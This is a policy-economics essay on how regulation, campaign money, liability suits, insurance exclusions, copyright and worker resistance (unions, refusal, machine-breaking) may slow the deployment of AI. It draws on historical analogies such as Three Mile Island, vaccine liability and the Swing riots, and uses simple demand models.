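California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act is broader and also covers companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

| Law | Main requirements | Can officials stop a release? |
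|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; test and reduce risks in the most powerful ones | Yes, by ordering a withdrawal |
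| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Show that the system meets the rules before selling it | Yes |

The three state laws are disclosure laws. They can embarrass a developer that has no safety plan or ignores its published one, and the Illinois audits will make either failure harder to hide. None of the laws sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

The direct cost of the three laws is tiny. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation in New York, $1 million, is about 16 minutes of sales. If a developer of Anthropic's size employed 100 people to comply with all three laws, at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year, or 0.15 percent of revenue. Even if it passed the whole cost on to customers, they would buy only 0.1 percent less at an elasticity of 0.6.

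A bill that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and reduced the fine. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later. Both states adopted laws despite the industry's opposition, but only after dropping the power to stop a release.

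If a law required approval before release and approval took three months, each new model would reach the public three months late. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as in METR's plot, the longest tasks the best public model could handle would be about 40 percent shorter than without the law. The gap would not widen as long as approval still took three months. Developers could keep using the unreleased model for their own research, so the law would slow deployment much more than capability.

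These laws have also arrived late. California's took effect just over three years after ChatGPT's release, and the first Illinois audits will come more than five years after it. In the delay model, a pressure with a three-year lag can cause overshoot if it is strong but has little effect if it is weak.

### Campaign money, Washington and China

The AI industry has tried to prevent stricter laws by paying for election campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals before the midterms. The best-known recipient is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It supports light regulation and a single national law in place of state laws. Its donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI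 president Greg Brockman.

Some of the industry's money supported regulation. Anthropic, for example, made large donations to Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards. According to Gage's figures, groups favoring stricter rules outspent those favoring lighter ones by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Describing the industry as united against regulation would therefore exaggerate the resistance.

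The largest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Senate race in South Carolina, its biggest bet on a competitive seat in the general election, and lost. Most Republicans either side backed also lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than AI money.

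Donors seem to have noticed. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter. But companies could easily afford to spend much more on lobbying, since the $180 million is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in that quarter. The amendments in New York also show that companies can win by negotiating over a bill's details after losing the public argument.

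Companies would gain more from a federal law that overrides the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) judged that the midterms had upset Republican plans to override state laws through Congress. Hashim expects any new federal law to override fewer state laws than earlier proposals would have. A compromise could still replace some state laws with a stricter federal one, which would not weaken regulation overall.

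Europe has retreated further. The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Technical standards were not ready, and European companies and the American government had pressed for relief. The EU left in place its rules for general-purpose models, which allow fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be around $1 billion at the pace of its sales in the first half of 2026.

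Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump resists a slowdown for this reason, even though leaders of some AI companies now call for one. However, slightly fewer than half of adults said that competing with China should be a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for human control. Democrats in Congress worry about China too, but WilmerHale expects them to investigate why the government approved sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Such an investigation would let them act on that worry without opposing safety rules at home.

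An arms race could quickly reverse the priorities in the AP-NORC poll if voters came to believe that China was about to overtake the United States. Before 1979, the oil crisis had given Americans a similar reason to favor nuclear power. President Carter was still calling for faster licensing in March 1979, the month of the Three Mile Island accident, but by April he described nuclear power as a last resort.

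### How long Europe has waited for AI products

Europe offers the clearest measurements of what regulation does to releases, because companies often launch in the United States first:

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
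| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |

Meta also withheld some of its image-processing models from the EU in 2024. However, most of the AI Act's rules did not yet apply when the companies made these decisions. Google and Meta had to answer questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed a competition law. Language and business priorities also explain some of the delays. Forecasters can therefore learn more from the table about general digital regulation than about laws that follow alarm over AI. The table also leaves out the many products that reached Europe without delay.

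Even delays like these have a small effect worldwide. Suppose that Europe accounts for a fifth of AI use, that use doubles every year, and that every product arrives there six months late. European use would be 29 percent lower than otherwise, and world use would be about 6 percent lower, which is equivalent to delaying worldwide growth by about one month. The effect on computing capacity would be smaller still, because a company short of chips can use the ones it would have used for Europe to serve customers elsewhere.

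A complete ban has also had a measurable but brief effect. On March 31, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, which suggests that people can get around a national ban on a popular online service within days.

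Genetically modified seeds were easier to keep out of a country than AI is, because crops grow in open fields, while a person can reach a banned AI service through a foreign internet address. Banks and hospitals can't easily hide the software they use, so regulation is likely to restrain licensed professions and large companies much more than individuals.

### Does regulation build trust?

Many supporters of AI regulation argue that it doesn't slow deployment. They say people and businesses hold back because they don't trust AI, and that credible rules would make them more willing to use it. If so, regulation would raise adoption, and the feedback loop would reinforce growth.

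A small extension of the demand model shows when this would happen. If rules raise the cost of AI by c percent and greater trust raises demand by a percent at any given price, adoption rises when

a > d·c

where d is the elasticity of demand. For the state disclosure laws, with c at 0.15 percent and d at 0.6, trust would have to add only 0.1 percent to demand. That is quite possible, but nobody could detect an effect so small. A six-month delay is another matter. If use doubles every year, trust would have to raise demand by 41 percent to make up for it.

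The stronger claim, that strict regulation restores public trust and adoption, fails for GM crops. After 2004, Europe had some of the world's strictest rules for GM food, including clear labels and thorough safety reviews. Yet European farmers planted hardly any more GM crops, and public support was lower in 2010 than in 2005. A defender of the claim could answer that the rules came after the public had lost trust, and that earlier rules might have preserved it.

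Adoption of AI has not depended much on trust either. Near-daily use has more than doubled while most Americans say AI is moving too fast. The same AI Act applies across the EU, but 42 percent of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 5 percent of Romanian ones. Differences in skills, wealth and existing software must explain most of that gap.

The trust argument is more convincing as a claim about accidents. Koomey and Hultman note that the nuclear industry had assured Americans that an accident like Three Mile Island could not happen, and that losing credibility did lasting damage apart from any new rules. If testing and incident reports prevent one widely publicized disaster, they may spare AI companies a much harsher law. A ten-month halt like the one in 1979 would cost them more than a century of the compliance spending assumed above, since Anthropic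 earns $50 million in about 13 hours.

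## Liability and insurance

People who blame an AI product for an injury can sue its maker under laws much older than AI, so lawsuits can restrain deployment without any new statute. More use of AI leads to more harm, and therefore to more claims. Those claims raise the cost that companies expect per user or lead insurers to exclude AI from their policies, and companies then withdraw AI from some uses.

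Liability puts more pressure on AI deployment as deployment grows only if the expected liability cost per use rises. That can happen when companies move into riskier work, when lawyers learn from one successful suit how to win others, or when insurers withdraw. If use and claims both double, revenue doubles too, and the cost per use stays the same. Liability then acts like a constant-rate tax and doesn't lower the growth rate.

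### When liability binds

If p is the chance that one use leads to a paid claim, and L is the average cost of a claim including lawyers' fees, the expected liability per use is

ℓ = p·L

A company that cannot raise its price will abandon a use when ℓ exceeds the profit it would otherwise earn. If it and its competitors all pass the cost on to customers, use changes by a factor of

(1 + ℓ/P)^(−d)

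where P is the price before liability and d is the elasticity of demand.

Suppose an AI service charges $5 for a medical consultation and makes a profit of $2. One consultation in 100,000 leads to a paid claim, and the average claim costs $500,000. Expected liability is then $5 per consultation, more than the profit. To earn the same profit, the service would have to charge $10, and at a price elasticity of 0.6 its use would fall by 34 percent. A service that drafts business letters for the same price might face such a claim once in 10 million uses. Its expected liability is 5 cents per letter, and passing that on to customers would reduce its use by 0.6 percent.

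A doctor who charged $100 and made harmful errors as often as a $5 AI service would need to raise the price by only 5 percent to cover the expected liability of $5. AI's low price therefore makes it more sensitive to liability than the professionals it competes with, even if it is safer. With half the doctor's error rate, the AI service would still have an expected liability of $2.50, more than its profit. If it raised its price to $7.50 to cover this, it would still be far cheaper than the doctor, so patients might keep switching to it.

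### Light aircraft and childhood vaccines

American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 light aircraft and business planes in 1978, about 2,000 in 1985 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. The manufacturers blamed lawsuits. The claims they paid had risen from about $24 million a year in the late 1970s to about $210 million in the mid-1980s.

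That is an increase from about $1,350 to more than $100,000 per new plane. But claims had risen about ninefold while sales had fallen about ninefold, so falling sales contributed as much to the increase as the lawsuits did. People could sue over any plane still flying, however old, but only sales of new planes brought in money to pay claims. A fall in sales for any reason therefore raised the liability cost per new plane, which reduced sales further.

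Skeptics of the manufacturers' account point out that sales had already dropped by three quarters by 1982, when fuel and borrowing were expensive and the country was in recession. Planes also last for decades, so the boom of the 1970s had left buyers with plenty of used ones. The manufacturers' best reply is that the economy recovered after 1982 but sales kept falling.

In 1994 Congress barred most suits over light aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making piston planes, and by 2000 the industry's annual shipments had tripled to about 2,800, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. This partial recovery suggests that liability did more to prevent a recovery than to cause the original collapse, though the evidence is imperfect because the law still allowed suits over newer planes.

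The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough is a clearer case, because states required it for school and demand hardly changed. Parents blamed the whooping cough component for brain damage, and by 1985 they were filing more than 200 suits a year. Later research found little evidence of a link, but the manufacturers still had to defend themselves. The list price of a dose rose from less than a dollar in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, including an $8 reserve for lawsuits.

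Although customers paid, manufacturers left the market because they could not predict their losses or buy enough insurance. For a time in 1984, only one company was selling the vaccine commercially, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster shots. In 1986, Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault. The law also made it harder to sue the manufacturers.

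In both the vaccine and aircraft industries, lawmakers reduced manufacturers' liability after it began to limit supply. They acted about two years after the vaccine shortage and eight years after Cessna stopped production. Such relief seems to come fastest when the public considers a product essential.

### Suits over chatbots

No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court records (Moen, 2026). The most important ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The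 parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

AI companies also lack a defense that helped the early internet. A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have refused to extend it to chatbots. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* (Pethokoukis) cites the law professor Eric Goldman, who called the idea that regulators would create a similar shield for AI an "ivory-tower fantasy." Congress did protect the aircraft and vaccine industries, but only after companies had stopped producing, which suggests that protection for AI may depend on companies withdrawing their products first.

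State governments, like families, have sued chatbot companies. Kentucky brought the first state suit over chatbot harm in January 2026, against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. Those eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The legal group Tech Justice Law has also helped private plaintiffs file about 16 complaints.

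If each of those 16 cost OpenAI $10 million, the total would be $160 million, or 1.2 percent of its 2025 revenue. The state suits could be more expensive, because consumer-protection laws often set a penalty for each violation. At $10,000 per violation, a court that counted each of 100,000 users as a separate violation could impose a penalty of $1 billion, about 8 percent of that revenue.

Even a settlement on the scale of the tobacco industry's might not stop sales of AI products. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. They immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers bore most of the cost, and the companies remained profitable.

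### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, citing potential litigation costs as one cause. But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company's revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Because the company made no profit per user, it could not have absorbed even a modest liability.

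Character.ai's app will probably survive the company's bankruptcy. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration and would keep the platform running. The deal includes 21 million accounts, so the buyer is paying about $1.50 per account. State regulators were raising objections before a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

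The lawsuits had a clearer effect on who could use the product. In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued and before any court had found the company liable, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to both lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers. Until the ban took effect, the company limited teenagers to two hours a day, and it planned to offer them tools for making videos and stories instead, according to Fortune (2025).

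### Why insurers are excluding AI

Most business insurance policies were written without AI in mind, and for years they covered AI losses because nothing in them excluded those losses. That is changing, as Lyons (2026) describes in *Arising Out of AI?*. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that create text, images, code or other content). Under the broadest exclusion, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), which also notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses.

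Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely have more than 120. Now suppose the businesses all use the same model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update causes all of them this loss. The average is still $100 million a year, but losses reach $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. If keeping $10 billion in capital available costs 5 percent a year, the insurer must collect $600 million a year in premiums instead of $100 million, which raises the average premium from $10,000 to $60,000.

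It is unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that their actual use will become clear only as policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most policies still did not mention AI in September. According to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty."

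Insurers excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance, and businesses kept using computers in the meantime. Fenwick, another law firm, thinks AI insurance is following a similar path. Exclusions matter more to a contractor or clinic whose clients require proof of insurance than to a company like Google, which can pay most claims itself.

Even the largest AI developers cannot insure against every risk. Anthropic's prospectus warned that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The nuclear industry had the same problem in 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. Congress added $500 million of government coverage and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

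### When an AI agent makes the mistake

The business that uses an AI agent usually bears the loss first. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A business that loses money because of an AI agent's mistake may not be able to recover it from the developer. Suppose a business pays a developer $100,000 a year for an agent that handles invoices, and the agent sends $5 million to a fraudster. Software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to about a year's fees, so the business would recover at most about $100,000. If its insurance doesn't cover the agent's mistakes, it loses the other $4.9 million or so. The obvious precaution is to have an employee approve every large payment. The agent may still process as many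 invoices, but with less autonomy.

Such losses are hard to find in the public record so far. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Agents are still new, and companies often settle disputes with their suppliers privately, so the sparse public record is weak evidence that the losses are small.

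### Copyright

In the largest AI settlement, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to authors who had sued it for downloading pirated copies. The judge had found that training a model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement is therefore a penalty for how Anthropic got the books, and a company that buys its copies can avoid this liability.

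Anthropic's growth has made the settlement much smaller relative to its revenue. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a CNBC report that the company's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. The settlement equaled nearly 60 percent of revenue for the first nine months of 2025 but only 4.5 percent for the same months of 2026. It is also about 1 percent of the $131 billion Anthropic has on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

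A verdict against Anthropic could have ruined the company. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful copyright infringement, or $75 billion for 500,000 books. That is nearly 30 times Anthropic's revenue over nine months of 2025, so even a small chance of such a verdict was a strong reason to settle.

The latest major ruling went against ROSS Intelligence, a much smaller company that had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether chatbot developers may train on copyrighted work. Legal fees can constrain a small company years before a judgment does. ROSS had shut down in early 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

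The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that training on copyrighted writing is legal and essential to national security.

Copyright damages depend on how many works a developer copied, not on how often people use the model. The cost per use therefore falls as use grows, so damages do not form much of a balancing loop. A royalty on sales would grow with use, but its effect could be small. If courts or negotiations led to a 5 percent royalty and developers passed it on, customers would buy about 3 percent less at an elasticity of 0.6. With use doubling every year, that would delay deployment by about two weeks. An order to withdraw a model would be far more disruptive, at least until the developer trained a replacement. Copyright also affects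 which human-written text developers can use, but that is a question of data supply.

### Children, medicine and driving

Liability affects what companies deploy more than how much they deploy. It most strongly deters uses where an error can kill someone and each use earns little. Companion chatbots for children meet both conditions, and juries are likely to sympathize with the plaintiffs. A company that excludes minors loses some users but removes a large part of its legal risk.

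Medical advice carries similar risks. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment until the pastor had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Developers can reduce their exposure by selling medical AI to doctors, who check its advice and carry malpractice insurance. The same liability is a much smaller share of a doctor's fee than of the price of AI advice, so it favors AI that assists doctors over AI that replaces them, even where replacing them would help more people.

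Self-driving cars show how much rare, very large verdicts can add to liability costs. A 2024 study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the insurer Swiss Re found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with 26 expected from human drivers. Even at $1 million each, those claims would cost about 8 cents a mile, a small part of the fare. But in 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. One such verdict over the same distance would cost Waymo nearly $10 a mile, probably more than it charges. Large companies can spread that risk over billions of miles, which gives them an advantage over smaller ones.

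Liability probably has a small effect on total AI use. Suppose that companion apps for children, medical advice and driving would otherwise make up a tenth of all AI use, and that liability halves their use. Total use would then be 5 percent lower, which is a delay of about one month if use doubles every year.

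## Resistance from workers

Workers can slow AI deployment by avoiding the technology, striking for contracts that limit it, relying on laws that reserve work for licensed people, or voting for politicians who promise to restrain it. In each case, as AI use spreads, more workers lose their jobs or expect to (+), more of them resist (+), and employers deploy less AI than they had planned (−).

| Channel | Who can stop deployment | How employers get around it |
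|---|---|---|
| Quiet refusal | Individual employees | Make AI use compulsory, or give the task to an AI agent |
| Strikes and contracts | Unions whose members can halt the business | Automate in ways the contract allows, or expand where there is no union |
| Professional licensing | State boards and legislatures | Have a licensed person sign off, or sell the service as general information |
| Votes | Legislators and governors | Lobby, or support payments to people who lose out |

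### How many jobs has AI taken?

Economists disagree about whether AI has caused job losses. The clearest sign that it has comes from American payroll records, which Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford analyzed in August 2025. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole company at once, but other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, are harder to rule out.

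In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They found that by 2024 chatbots had not changed average pay or hours by more than about 1 percent. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labor movement, doubts that AI is to blame for rising unemployment among young Americans. Unemployment has risen over three years for those with and without degrees, even though graduates are much more likely to work in exposed jobs.

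These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Danish study mainly follows people who already had jobs, so it could miss companies that stopped hiring beginners. A weak economy could also be raising unemployment for all young people while AI raises it further for some graduates. Both academic studies predate the AI agents of 2026, so neither is a good guide to current job losses.

Even the larger estimated job loss would be hard to notice. Americans aged 22 to 25 hold roughly 12 million jobs. If a fifth of those are in the most exposed occupations, losing 13 percent of them would eliminate about 300,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of all employment. By comparison, employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

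The feedback depends on what people believe, however, and *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that employers have already cited AI in layoffs of tens of thousands of workers. Some labor advocates call this a pretext for cuts that companies wanted anyway. People can be just as angry even if AI isn't the real reason, and *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) described public anger over such layoffs spreading by June. A Senate bill from November 2025 would make the losses easier to see by requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the government.

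### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best evidence that job losses cause unrest comes from rural England. In 1830, farm workers began burning barns and smashing threshing machines, which separate grain from husks, in the name of a fictional "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents followed. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers and farming surveys for mentions of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent of those with one.

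That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the machines' effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines. They had no more unrest than other parishes before 1830, but clearly more unrest afterward.

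By this method, each additional machine caused about 6.5 riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but published advertisements mention a machine in only 36 of them. If the records include about a ninth of the machines, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

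The machines caused this much unrest because the losses were concentrated. Threshing had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. Winter unemployment was only modestly higher on average where the machines had spread (7.6 percent, compared with 5.5 percent elsewhere), but the people affected lived in the same villages and lost their work in the same months. Access to other jobs reduced the unrest. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, though this result rests on simpler correlations.

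Workers seldom organize against gradual job losses. When an employer leaves posts empty, the people who would have filled them never meet. Caprettini and Voth contrast the threshers with telephone operators and secretaries, who were a small part of the workforce and lost their jobs slowly. A union at Yale University says something similar is happening to its nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers through "passive automation", in which the workforce shrinks without mass layoffs (Deminne (2026), in *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*).

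Leicht's contrast between weaving and farming suggests that job losses provoke unrest when they happen quickly. The Swing riots only partly fit this pattern. Threshing machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but the violence began only twenty years later, set off by a bad harvest and news of revolutions abroad. Slow job losses to AI could likewise cause little unrest until a recession makes new jobs scarce.

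### When machine-breaking delayed machines

Whether riots slow a technology depends on whether its owners expect to keep their machines. Suppose a machine saves S a year, interest and wear cost a fraction i of its value each year, and rioters destroy it with a yearly probability q. It is then worth about

S/(i + q)

If the interest rate is 10 percent, a 4 percent annual risk of destruction reduces a machine's value by 29 percent, and a 30 percent risk reduces it by 75 percent. The government can change this risk by deciding whether to protect the owner.

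Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* describes one case in which worker resistance helped delay mechanization and one in which it failed to stop it. In 1789, crowds around Rouen destroyed hundreds of spinning machines. The French state was collapsing, manufacturers did not trust it to protect them, and most mechanization did not happen until Napoleon took power ten years later. In England, the Luddites broke about 1,000 of 25,000 knitting frames in a year. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death and sent 12,000 troops, and mechanization continued. The rioters were only part of the cause of the French delay, since France also had a recession, a revolution and a long war.

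The British government was just as harsh in 1830, when soldiers put down the Swing riots and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19. Yet in an early draft of their study, *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this claim, so it is weaker evidence than the finding about riots. If the claim is right, the reason may be that farmers had little to lose by giving in to the rioters. Winter labor was cheap, and a farmer who dismissed hand threshers had to help support them through a local tax.

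Most AI runs in guarded buildings far from the people it replaces, so q is close to zero. Driverless cars are more exposed. During protests over immigration raids in June 2025, crowds in Los Angeles burned several Waymo taxis, and the company briefly stopped serving part of the city.

### Refusing to use AI at work

Employees who dislike AI take less risk by not using it than by damaging it. In a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI plans, which could mean only that they refused to use the tools. If that many refused permanently, AI use at work would be up to 31 percent lower. If use doubles every year, that is a delay of about six months.

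The real delay is probably much shorter. Some people who refuse the company's tool use another one, and in a large survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG the same year, more than half of the employees who used AI said they had concealed it. Employers can also require workers to use AI. Coinbase's chief executive said in 2025 that the company had fired engineers who had not tried its AI coding tools and had no good reason for it.

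Workers' refusal to use AI is a weak balancing loop. As AI improves, workers who avoid it fall further behind their colleagues, which makes refusal harder to sustain. Employers can also give whole tasks to AI agents that don't need anyone's cooperation. To replace workers, an agent would need their knowledge of unusual cases, which they may still be able to withhold, but this is very hard to measure.

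### What union contracts restrict

Hollywood's writers were the first large group of American workers to win limits on generative AI through a strike, which lasted 148 days in 2023 (Carpenter, *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers’ new WGA contract*). Under the resulting contract, studios may use AI themselves, but they may not require writers to use it or give it a writing credit, and they must tell writers when material they receive came from AI. The renewal, which runs until May 2030, keeps these terms. It also requires companies to notify the union when they license scripts for training commercial AI and to discuss the license if asked (Writers Guild of America, *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*), though they do not need the union's agreement to license the scripts.

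The actors' 2023 contract bars studios from using a digital replica of a performer without consent and, in most cases, further payment (SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Principal Performer Basics* (2024)). But the union acknowledges in its answers to members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who withholds consent. An unknown actor, unlike a star, may therefore have to consent or lose the part.

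In 2026 the actors' union negotiated over synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any particular person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the union was expected to ask studios to pay as much for a synthetic performer as for a human one, and that the studios rejected the idea. Instead, studios stated that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", which the contract does not define. A producer who wants to do so must bargain with the union, which expects the process to take about a month, and an arbitrator can award damages above what a human would have earned. These terms are a real deterrent for a production on a tight schedule, but they matter less to one that plans for synthetic actors from the start and do not apply to companies without a union contract.

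Dockworkers won stricter terms after the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut East and Gulf Coast ports for three days in October 2024. The union's contract with USMX, the employers' association, runs until September 2030 and bans both equipment "devoid of human interaction" and remotely operated cranes for unloading ships. Employers may still remotely operate the cranes that stack containers, but they must have at least one operator per machine when serving trucks and ships at the same time.

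Any other new technology that affects jobs needs agreement with the union or a ruling from an arbitrator. The steps can take 210 days, plus the arbitration itself. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about the cost of 18 operators at $200,000 each. A terminal that could replace more than 18 operators might prefer to pay. The union may also stop work if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, which is a stronger penalty than the fine.

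These rules still allow a good deal of automation. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that Virginia's port planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had. Employers agreed to add one job per crane, which still leaves fewer jobs than before. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes instead of operating them.

Few workers exposed to AI have a contract with AI terms. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represent 11.2 percent of American workers, but only 4.4 percent of those in computer occupations and 1.1 percent of those in finance. Journalists are better organized. Their main union has 85 to 90 contracts with AI terms, and at Politico it forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, which management then dismantled. *As AI Threatens Tech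 Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) notes that members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections in May 2026.

If every union in the country halved AI use in its members' jobs, and those jobs would otherwise use AI as much as other jobs, total use at work would be 5.6 percent lower. With use doubling every year, this would delay its growth by one month. If only 4.4 percent of AI use is in unionized jobs, which is the unionized share of computer occupations, the delay would be less than two weeks.

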